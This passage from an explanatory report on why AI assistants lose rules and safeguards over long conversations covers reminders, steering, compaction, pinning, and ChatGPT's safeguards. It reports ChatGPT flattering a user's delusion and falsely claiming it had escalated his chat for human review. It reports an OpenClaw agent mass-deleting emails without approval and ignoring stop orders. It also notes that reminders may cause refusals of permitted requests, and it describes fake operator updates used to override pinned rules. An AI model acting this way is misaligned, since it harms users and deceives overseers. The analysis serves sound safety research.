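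The wording of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Repeating the full description slowed the decline more than the pointer did (p = 0.008), whereas triggered reminders had no clear overall advantage over those on a fixed schedule (p = 0.77). Triggering also sent both the pointer and the full description more often than the fixed schedule did. Triggered reminders come only after the model has drifted, while scheduled ones can come earlier.

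The 87% figure needs more caution because the model that wrote the tailored instructions saw the same 18 items that the judges scored, so it could write instructions to target them. It also used recent dialogue, which the other reminders did not, and the researchers never tested tailored instructions on a fixed schedule. Tailored wording is promising, but the result doesn't show which part of the method was responsible.

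Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect was short-lived. With fixed reminders, the score fell by about 5 points between checks when there was no reminder between them. When there was a reminder, the score fell by 0.6 points with the pointer and rose by 0.8 points with the full description. The 5-point figure exaggerates the contrast because it includes the early decline before any reminder, but the pattern resembles that of the single reminder in the invented example.

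For an office assistant, the comparison favours repeating "do not disclose anyone's salary" in full over telling the model to remember earlier instructions. A tailored reminder could add that the person now asking is not the head of personnel. However, a monitor that can detect this could also block the reply, which would be safer than relying on the model to follow a reminder.

### Whether drift stops

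Dongre and colleagues found that drift settled at a stable level, but the simulated students kept slipping further out of character until the end of the conversation. The two studies differ in task, length and measure, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

A customer-service agent keeps asking about the order or the flight, which brings the customer's goal back into the conversation. The student's friend asked about lectures and homework and never restated the student's symptoms. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests this difference as a partial explanation, though the researchers did not test it. Most of an office assistant's work resembles the student's case, since travel bookings and seating plans contain no reminder about salaries.

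An eight-turn experiment can miss a slow decline, and even 14 turns may be too few to show that a decline eventually stops. Without reminders, the students' scores fell by about 20 points, fastest at first. The fitted rate of 2.4 points per check accounts for 12 of those points over the last five intervals, which leaves about 8 for the first. Because the decline had slowed so much, a longer experiment might have shown the scores levelling off. But they would have had to level off eventually, since they had already fallen to 7.6 out of 54 and could not go below zero.

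The measures also use different baselines. The student study compared each conversation with its own beginning, whereas Dongre and colleagues compared two models at the same turn. If both models moved away from the goal together, the distance between them could stay the same. Their measure also covers whole replies, so disclosing one salary in an otherwise ordinary message might barely change it.

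Even if drift levels off, operators need to know how well the model follows its rules at that point. GPT-4o-mini did not drift in Gamage's test either, but it complied too poorly to be useful.

### Steering the model from inside

A reminder works by adding text to the model's input. *DIAL* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, describes a method that instead changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A small added network takes the instruction as input and adjusts these activations at every token. The adjustment doesn't depend on the model attending to an old message, so it might hold up well in a long conversation.

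The researchers tested this with Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, in conversations of ten unrelated requests. The model was instructed to bring in a particular concept, such as superhero stories, and judges scored how strongly each reply expressed it from 0 to 2. With the instruction only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10, almost the same as with no instruction (0.16). With steering, the score still fell, but more slowly, from 1.55 at turn 1 to 1.13 at turn 2 and 0.69 at turn 10.

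Without steering, most of the loss came at the second turn, which is very early for drift. The model may have assumed that the instruction attached to the first question applied only to that question. Copying from its earlier answer is unlikely to explain the loss, since a first answer full of superheroes should have led to more of them.

The weakening under steering probably came partly from training the added network only on single exchanges. The researchers trained another version in which half of the examples began with one to four earlier, unrelated turns. Training it took 12 hours of processor time instead of 4. Its overall score, which also covers fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original version's score had dropped to 0.75 by the last turn.

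Repeating the instruction in every message, without steering, gave an overall score of 1.34 at turn 10. Adding the original steering method raised the score to 1.47. Repetition alone did about as well as the longer-trained version did with a single instruction. Companies that rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't access its internals, but they can still repeat the instruction.

### Finding the rule to repeat

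To repeat a rule that someone typed into the chat, software must first identify which of the user's messages contains it. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, used a small language model for this. The model has to distinguish standing rules, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words", from single requests, such as one to summarise an article in 200 words. The software then places the standing rules at the start of the context at every turn, much as pinning does when a conversation is compacted.

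When Hong and colleagues removed this block of rules, their system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. That drop mostly shows the effect of a missing rule. Their system includes only past turns selected for their similarity to the current question, so it would seldom include an old rule about length. The salary rule could also go missing if the sorting model overlooked it.

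### The reminder in long Claude conversations

Anthropic uses a reminder of this kind in its consumer apps. The *System Prompts* entry for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, lists a "long_conversation_reminder" among several notices that the company may send to the model. According to the entry, the reminder "exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations." Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message, and the model should follow it if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

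This position has the advantage of keeping the reminder recent, but it also puts Anthropic's text inside the user's message, where a user could type a fake reminder that claims to lift a restriction. The prompt therefore tells Claude that Anthropic never sends reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions, and that it should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message. Developers can avoid this problem by using the mid-conversation system messages on recent Claude models, because those messages do not come from the user.

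Some users disliked the effect. An undated essay in UX Magazine quotes one who complained that every sufficiently long conversation turned into "a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are." The essay describes Claude working well with someone at first, then becoming critical and suspicious once the reminder appears. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to complain, so they don't show how often this happened. But they suggest a drawback that the experiments hardly measured, which is that a reminder can change how a model treats someone who has done nothing wrong.

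The reminder was still in use on 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which describes it slightly more briefly. The advice on mental health has changed in a way that is relevant to the complaints. When Claude is concerned about someone's state of mind, it should now raise the concern kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation." Under both prompts, the model should also not treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality. Anthropic does not link the new advice to the complaints, and the two prompts are for different models.

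Neither prompt gives the reminder's wording, the conversation length that triggers it or any figures on whether it works. Anthropic's *System prompts*, the current index page, says the company publishes only one version of each current model's prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published prompts also don't cover Anthropic's agents, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). So they don't show whether Claude Code or Claude Cowork receives the same reminder.

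### What reminders cost

Reminders use more tokens if they stay in the history. Suppose the salary rule is 20 tokens long and the software adds it to each of 30 messages. If every copy stays, the request at turn 30 contains 600 tokens of reminders. Because the software resends the history with every request, the model processes 9,300 tokens of reminders over the conversation (20 × (1 + 2 + … + 30)). If the software deletes each copy after the reply, as in the student experiment, the total is 600. For a 2,000-token policy document, the totals are 930,000 and 60,000.

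Triggered reminders require monitoring for drift. The student experiment used four models to fill in an 18-item questionnaire at every check, and the tailored version used a fifth call to write the instruction. That is a lot of extra work, given that a fixed schedule did about as well with the same wording.

Extra instructions can also make a model's work worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* (2026) reports that the company shortened the prompt because its newest models did better with a shorter one. An Anthropic employee said that examples tended to constrain the models. This suggests repeating the few rules that protect something important and leaving out preferences about style.

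The harm from unnecessary reminders is harder to estimate. A fixed schedule sends reminders whether or not anything is wrong, and a trigger can fire on harmless variation. If the reminder repeats a secrecy rule, the assistant is likely to refuse someone who is allowed to have the information. After reading "do not disclose anyone's salary" for the thirtieth time, it might withhold Dana's pay from the head of personnel, who needs it for the budget. A reminder that also states who may receive the figures would reduce that risk, provided the software can identify who is asking.

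## ChatGPT's safeguards in very long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in a crisis are more reliable in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, the company wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might rightly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

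The training itself stays intact, but its effect on the replies weakens. The cause may be drift, or the messages with the warning signs may have dropped out of the text the model reads, so that the latest request looks harmless. OpenAI's description fits drift, but the company did not say how long a conversation gets before replies worsen or how often this happens.

As a second layer of protection, ChatGPT uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to block replies that go against the model's safety training. OpenAI said that some content had got past them, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

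### The Raine lawsuit

In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his suicide, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*. OpenAI mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" in its statement but did not name any.

The parents' arguments include strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI's admission about long conversations could support that argument, since few customers would expect a safeguard to depend on the length of a conversation.

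In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT, which they call a product defect. Their accounts of what caused the deaths remain allegations.

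### Allan Brooks and GPT-4o

Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, has let a researcher read his conversations. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists his case alongside Raine's. Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a new form of mathematics that could take down the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default that August.

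Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) notes that they contain more than a million words. GPT-4o could not read that much at once, so by the third week, much of the first week's text must have been outside its context window. The delusion probably lasted because Brooks and ChatGPT kept restating it, so the recent messages always contained enough to continue from.

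#### What the classifiers found

In March 2025, two months before these conversations, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying users' emotional well-being. They measure, among other things, whether the chatbot validates a user's feelings. Adler ran some of them on parts of the transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*).

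OpenAI already had software that could have picked out this conversation, but it is unclear whether the company was using it on live chats. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop."

The percentages describe the sample as a whole, so they don't show whether the chatbot drifted, becoming more agreeable over three weeks, or agreed with everything from the first day. The second is quite possible, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update earlier that year because it made the model too agreeable. Comparing the classifiers' results for the first and last days would help settle this.

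The sample also lacks a comparison with ordinary conversations. ChatGPT might agree just as steadily with someone planning a birthday party, and a classifier that also flagged that conversation would be of little use. Before relying on such a tool, OpenAI would need to know how often it flags conversations where nothing is wrong.

#### False reports of a safety review

When Brooks realised ChatGPT had misled him, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later said the session had received several critical flags and was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

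Brooks then reported severe psychological harm to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features, testing whether it describes them honestly, and staffing support teams properly. Operators of any agent could similarly learn not to treat a model's assurance that a safeguard worked as evidence that it did.

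#### What one case can show

Adler studied this conversation because it had already gone badly wrong. It shows that such a failure can happen to someone with no history of mental illness and continue for weeks without an effective intervention, but not how often this happens, even among 300-hour conversations.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. This extends the evidence beyond Brooks, but only to other people with delusions. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at a large medical centre where cases of "AI psychosis" appeared to be rare, and 61% of them involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A hospital sees only people who seek or receive treatment, so the study would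 miss someone who recovered at home, as Brooks did.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* mentions 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 560,000 people. The figure includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and people whom it answered well, so it is not a count of cases like Brooks's.

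### Reminders to take a break

OpenAI introduced its first measure aimed at long sessions on 4 August 2025, about three weeks before its statement on safety training. ChatGPT began to show a pop-up that asks, "is this a good time for a break?", and the user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful" (*What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). OpenAI did not say in the announcement how long a session must last to trigger the pop-up, or give any evidence about whether people stop when they see it. Some laws now require similar reminders.

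This pop-up is for the user, unlike Anthropic's long-conversation reminder, which adds text for the model to read. A break might help someone sleep, or talk to a friend who doubts the new mathematics. But it doesn't reduce drift in the model, because the model continues from the same history when the user returns to the chat.

Starting a new chat clears the history, which is why Adler suggested that companies encourage users to do so more often. Zeff reports that OpenAI says it already does this, but the company's two August posts describe only reminders to take a break.

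### The 95% figure for long conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first figure for how well the safeguards last. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. OpenAI had built a new set of difficult long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. The accompanying test covered users who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, and an updated version of GPT-5 stayed safer as those conversations grew longer.

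OpenAI's text does not specify whether the 95% figure is for whole conversations or single replies. If it is for conversations, about one difficult conversation in 20 went wrong. If it is for replies, and failures were independent, the chance of getting through 50 replies without a failure would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make that chance higher.

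OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, without selecting for length. The model complied with the company's policy in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. This set and the long-conversation set contain different conversations, so comparing their results does not show that the model is safer in long conversations than in general. OpenAI picked hard cases for both sets, so neither set's results describe ordinary use.

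To check some of this work, mental health specialists compared how GPT-5 and GPT-4o replied to difficult messages about suicide and self-harm. They found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers. Pairs of specialists agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect model would not score 100% with every specialist.

Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified problematic exchanges and for not committing to regular updates. Adler objected more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that make them look good.

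In an outside experiment described by McGill University, researchers in London played a user with delusions in 16 scenarios with eight models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The user stated the delusion openly in half the scenarios and hinted at it in the others. Some models protected the user better than others. But each conversation lasted only 12 turns, a tiny fraction of the length of Brooks's, so the experiment can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figure for long conversations.

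### Safety summaries

A model that never drifts could still miss a danger that becomes apparent only over several conversations. Suppose a user writes in one chat that a former colleague deserves to suffer, and a week later asks in a new chat how to find someone's home address. The second request is ordinary by itself, and the model can't detect the risk because the new session starts without the first chat.

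OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was researching this problem. Its answer came in May 2026 with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier parts of a user's history that matter for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how they work:

- A separate model, trained for reasoning about safety, writes the note.
- The note covers only context relevant to safety. OpenAI distinguishes it from ChatGPT's ordinary memory.
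- OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time.
- ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then try to calm the situation, refuse to give details or suggest something safer.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the history the model should consider, and for how long. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully and to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation.

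The company then measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply in simulated high-risk conversations. The gains within a single long conversation come from the changes to training and policy, since the earlier messages belong to the same chat. The gains across conversations also involve the notes. The published figures for these cross-conversation gains are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

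| Test | Type of risk | Reported improvement in safe replies | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

These appear to be relative gains, and OpenAI published no starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a model at 90% would be far safer than one at 30%. The last column is based on the final rate being at most 100%. A rate that grew by half must have started at 67% or lower (100 ÷ 1.5). So before the update, the model failed to give the intended reply at least a third of the time in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

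That seems hard to reconcile with the 95% reliability OpenAI had reported seven months earlier, most likely because the tests differ. In the October test, the user asked for dangerous instructions, so the model could recognise the danger from the request itself. In the May test, the risk became clear only gradually, and an earlier message changed the meaning of a later one. A model could do well on the first test and poorly on the second. OpenAI also designed the May test around difficult cases, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower.

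OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because an average of 4.34 could include a small share of badly wrong notes. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would not cover much of what ChatGPT told Brooks, such as that he had made a mathematical discovery, unless he had also seemed likely to hurt himself or someone else.

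### Starting again without losing the warning

A new chat benefits someone in Brooks's position because it removes the weeks of agreement that the model would otherwise continue. Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, as Nolan recounts. Gemini didn't have ChatGPT's earlier replies in its context, but it was also a different model, so the episode doesn't show how much the clean start helped. ChatGPT's ordinary memory could undo part of the benefit of a new chat by bringing the supposed discovery into it.

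Starting a new chat is dangerous for someone who mentioned suicide in the old one. The trained safeguard is back at full strength, but the model no longer has the information that should trigger it. In the salary example, by contrast, a reset that removed both the spreadsheet and the rule would at least have kept Dana's pay confidential. OpenAI therefore has reasons both to encourage new chats and to carry some information over between them.

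A safety summary is a reasonable compromise, since a few factual sentences expose less than a full transcript and don't bring back the old chat's tone. But a note that someone may be suicidal is among the most sensitive things a company can store about a person, and it can affect a later conversation about something else. In terms of contextual integrity, sharing this information between conversations is easiest to defend when it leads to help for that same person.

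It is harder to defend if someone else is using the account, because the note can reveal something even if it never appears on the screen. A relative who asks a harmless question and gets an unusually cautious answer with a crisis line number may guess what the account's owner had written.

Some notes will also concern people who were never at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a hypothetical detector found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI makes the same point about its own measurements, comparing them to tests for rare diseases. A detector that required stronger evidence would produce fewer false notes but miss more people in danger.

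How serious a mistake is depends partly on who can see the note. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, but that human reviewers could refer cases involving an imminent threat to other people. OpenAI describes the notes only as context for ChatGPT's replies and does not mention reviewers. In its announcement, OpenAI also does not say how many days the "limited time" lasts, or describe a way for users to read a note, correct it or remove it by deleting the chat it came from.

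## The deleted inbox and the loss of rules in summaries

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an AI agent had begun deleting her email after she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. Yue believed compaction had removed her instruction from the conversation. This is one anecdote, but a controlled experiment published in June found that compaction can have this effect on several current models.

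### Yue's account

According to two of her posts reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue had asked the agent to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, according to a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. In her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

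Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm and told it not to do that at 6:01. She wrote "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down the processes there.

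"During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. This is her own diagnosis, and her posts do not include the summary, which could have confirmed it. Her diagnosis fits the difference between the two inboxes, because a small inbox might never have triggered compaction. But a large inbox also puts more text between an instruction and the agent's next action, so the same difference could have arisen if the instruction was still in the context but had less influence on the agent, as in Gamage's experiment.

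Another user suspected that Yue's configuration files told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find but might have missed something, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet."

The agent later admitted violating Yue's instructions, but this is poor evidence about the cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue had mentioned her orders not to act without approval when she asked it what happened, so the model could have got the rule from her question. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule, but if Yue is right, the agent no longer had access to that rule.

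Losing the original instruction would not explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Those messages were only minutes old, and compaction in OpenClaw normally leaves recent messages alone. Perhaps the agent did not read them until it had finished a series of commands, but her posts don't show whether this happened. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her about OpenClaw's built-in stop command, a message containing only the word "stop". Each of her messages contained other words.

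Yue lost emails rather than secrets, but an agent could expose confidential information in the same way if it lost an instruction to show its user every reply before sending it.

### The same request before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this with ConstraintRot, a benchmark of nine tasks, each with one rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session begins with the rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work, and ends with a request that the agent can fulfil only by breaking the rule. The request contains all the information needed, so a refusal can't be due to a missing file or address. The agent must answer with a single tool call, which the software records but does not carry out. A program then checks the call for the prohibited effect, for example by comparing the recipient's address with the company's domain.

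Chen defines decay as the increase in violations that compaction alone causes:

decay = v(M, [C(H), r]) − v(M, [H, r])

- M is the model acting as the agent.
- H is the conversation before the final request, including the rule.
- C(H) is the same conversation after compaction.
- r is the prohibited request, which is identical in both cases.
- v is the probability that the model breaks the rule, given the text in brackets.

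If an agent never emails an outsider when the full conversation is in its context, but does so in 40% of trials after compaction, the decay is 40 percentage points.

The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering seven models under seven conditions. In each condition, each model attempted every task three times, for 27 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a violation under the three conditions most relevant here.

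| Model | No rule given | Rule visible in full conversation | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

The first column matters because a model may decline a request even when no rule forbids it. The models took the prohibited action in 47% of trials with no rule and 0% with a visible rule, so the visible rule prevented 47 percentage points of violations. After compaction, the rule prevented only 17 points, a drop of 30. A larger run with five of the models estimated the drop at 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

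DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never been given it. Chen suggests that the summary makes the prohibited task look like ordinary unfinished work. That could be so, but DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 27 trials after compaction and 10 of 27 when never given it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries so that keeping the rule would mean leaving out other content, and ended every session with a request to break the rule. Most office conversations contain no such request, and most summaries have more room, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents lose a rule.

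### Missing rules and long conversations

Compaction removes the rule from some conversations, but it also shortens the text and rewords the task. To find out which change mattered, Chen had a language model judge whether each of 405 compacted conversations still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 that still contained it and 38% in the 315 that did not. Two thirds of these conversations came from conditions where Chen had added material to push the rule out, because anyone who can get text into an agent's context may be able to influence what its summary omits.

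The judge could have been wrong about some summaries. A simple keyword search matched its labels in 83% of cases. By that search, violation rates across all seven models were 1% with the rule and 43% without it. The 43% is close to the 47% for models that had never received a rule, as expected if the summary had deleted the rule. Chen also had three models vote on a smaller set of 81 conversations, with nearly the same result. But one of the three labelled every summary as missing the rule, so its vote added no information.

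This is still a correlation, because a summary that keeps the rule may be better in other ways too. Chen therefore edited the summaries, using GLM-5.1 as the agent. GLM broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out, and in 0% when Chen put it back into the same summary. The rate was also 0% in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens with the rule in view, so length alone did not cause the failures.

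That last result covers only one model and a fairly short conversation. Gamage's models broke formatting rules in contexts of similar length, though a rule about bullet points is easier to break by accident than a rule about whom to email. Chen's test excludes length as the cause of these violations, but it can't show that a model would keep following a visible rule for 150,000 tokens.

#### Swapping the summarising model

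In the main experiment, a model might have done well because it wrote good summaries or because it was cautious as an agent. Chen separated the two by having one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 trials for each pair. These trials used only the five company-specific rules, which models were more likely to break. The table shows the percentage of violations.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
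|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |

GLM never broke the rule after compaction in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in more than half of the trials when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Its good result came mostly from its own summaries. An operator who switches to a cheaper model just for summarising could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent.

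When a summary drops the rule, the agent's own caution evidently still matters, even if it matters less than whether the rule is there. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate was 93% when DeepSeek was the agent and 33% when Claude was. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent therefore goes too far.

#### Shorter summaries and repeated compaction

Chen also varied the length of the summary. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. DeepSeek's violations rose from 20% to 65%. Losses at 15 words are unsurprising, since that is barely enough to state the task. It is more worrying that about one summary in eight lost the rule even with 300 words available, which is plenty of room for a one-sentence rule.

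According to Chen, real deployments tend towards the risky end of this range because developers compact aggressively to save money. Chen cites reports of compaction starting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Those figures are for how early compaction starts, but the experiment varied the length of the summary, and a developer can compact early and still allow a long summary.

Compacting early carries a different risk because it means compacting more often. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Once a summary omits a rule, the next one has nothing to copy, so every summary has to include it. If each summary had an 80% chance of keeping the rule, the chance of keeping it through four rounds would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

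Software can also shorten a conversation without writing a summary. Dropping the oldest messages gave a violation rate of 38%, compared with 26% for model-written summaries in the same comparison. Keeping both the beginning and the end gave 0%, because the rule was at the beginning in every session. This method might keep the salary rule from turn 2, but not a rule that the head of personnel added at turn 15.

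### Where the rule was and what it prohibited

Chen tested the same company-specific rules in four positions, using three models. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was loaded as a memory entry and 33 when a tool returned it.

The memory result applies to agents that load a note into the conversation once and then summarise it with everything else. It does not apply to agents that reread the note from disk after each compaction, as some current products do. The salary rule was placed in a user instruction, where the increase was largest.

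The rise in violations after compaction also depended on the type of rule. The next table shows the rise in percentage points. Each figure covers 21 trials, three for each of the seven models.

| Rule | Type | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Company | 62 |
| Do not send status reports by email | Company | 43 |
| Buy nothing over $100 | Company | 43 |
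| Run database commands only in an approved region | Company | 33 |
| Do not delete tables from a live database | General safety | 14 |
| Do not read a secret SSH key, which gives access to other computers | General safety | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | General safety | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | General safety | 0 |

On average, the increase was 50 points for the company rules and 6 for the general safety norms. Training had already made the models reluctant to hand over a social security number, so they tended to refuse with or without the rule, but it could not have taught them a particular company's rules, such as a $100 cap on purchases. The smaller increase for the safety norms therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the summaries kept them better.

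This is partly reassuring for confidentiality, since the most recognisable kinds of secret have a second layer of protection. However, the 10-point increase for the secret key represents only two trials out of 21. Even if the true rate of disclosing a social security number were 10%, Chen would have had about a one in nine chance of seeing no disclosures in 21 trials.

Much confidential information doesn't look secret by itself. In one of Chen's examples, the agent declines to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer, then sends it after compaction. Lawyers receive contracts all the time, and only the company's rule made this email a breach. The salary question falls between the two types, since a model may be cautious about a named person's pay but has just spent several turns helping with a budget full of salaries.

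Testing an agent only with obvious secrets could therefore give an operator false confidence. An assistant that refuses to reveal a social security number after a compaction may still have lost every rule specific to the company. A better test would repeat, after the compaction, a request that only the company's policy forbids.

### Pinning

In Chen's remedy, called pinning, the software stores the rule's exact wording separately, leaves it out of compaction and puts it back into the context after every summary. It also checks each time that the compacted conversation still contains the rule. The model needs no further training.

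Pinning reduced violations after compaction to 0% in all seven models. The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. The software inserts it once per compaction, so it uses far fewer tokens than a reminder in every message.

A pinned prohibition could also make an agent refuse legitimate requests. Chen tested this with seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the limit. With pinning, three models completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted conversation. But the rules in this test had clear boundaries. The salary rule makes no exception for the head of personnel, so the pinned version, like a reminder, should list who may see the figures.

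#### Where pinning fails

Chen tested attacks on pinning across three models, with 60 trials per condition. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text caused no violations. Violations occurred in 2% of trials when the software summarised tool output containing a notice that the policy no longer applied. The most effective attack, a recent message posing as an operator update that replaced the pinned rules, raised the violation rate to 17%.

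Adding a label saying that the pinned text came from the operator and that later messages couldn't change it lowered that figure to 10%. With 60 trials per condition, the difference is about four trials, so the label may have helped less than it appears. The underlying problem is that real and fake updates both reach the model as text. Ignoring every update wouldn't solve this, because the head of personnel may want to change her rule. Chen recommends a separate channel for the operator that nobody can imitate by writing a message. The mid-conversation system messages on recent Claude models are a step in this direction.

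The software also has to recognise a rule before it can pin it. Chen's benchmark states each rule explicitly, and the paper excludes rules that the software cannot extract as a quotation. In an office, the head of personnel might only say that she would rather people didn't start comparing pay. The model that Hong and colleagues used to pick out standing rules might catch some remarks like this.

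Nor does pinning prevent drift, since it guarantees only that the rule is in the context.

### What current products keep

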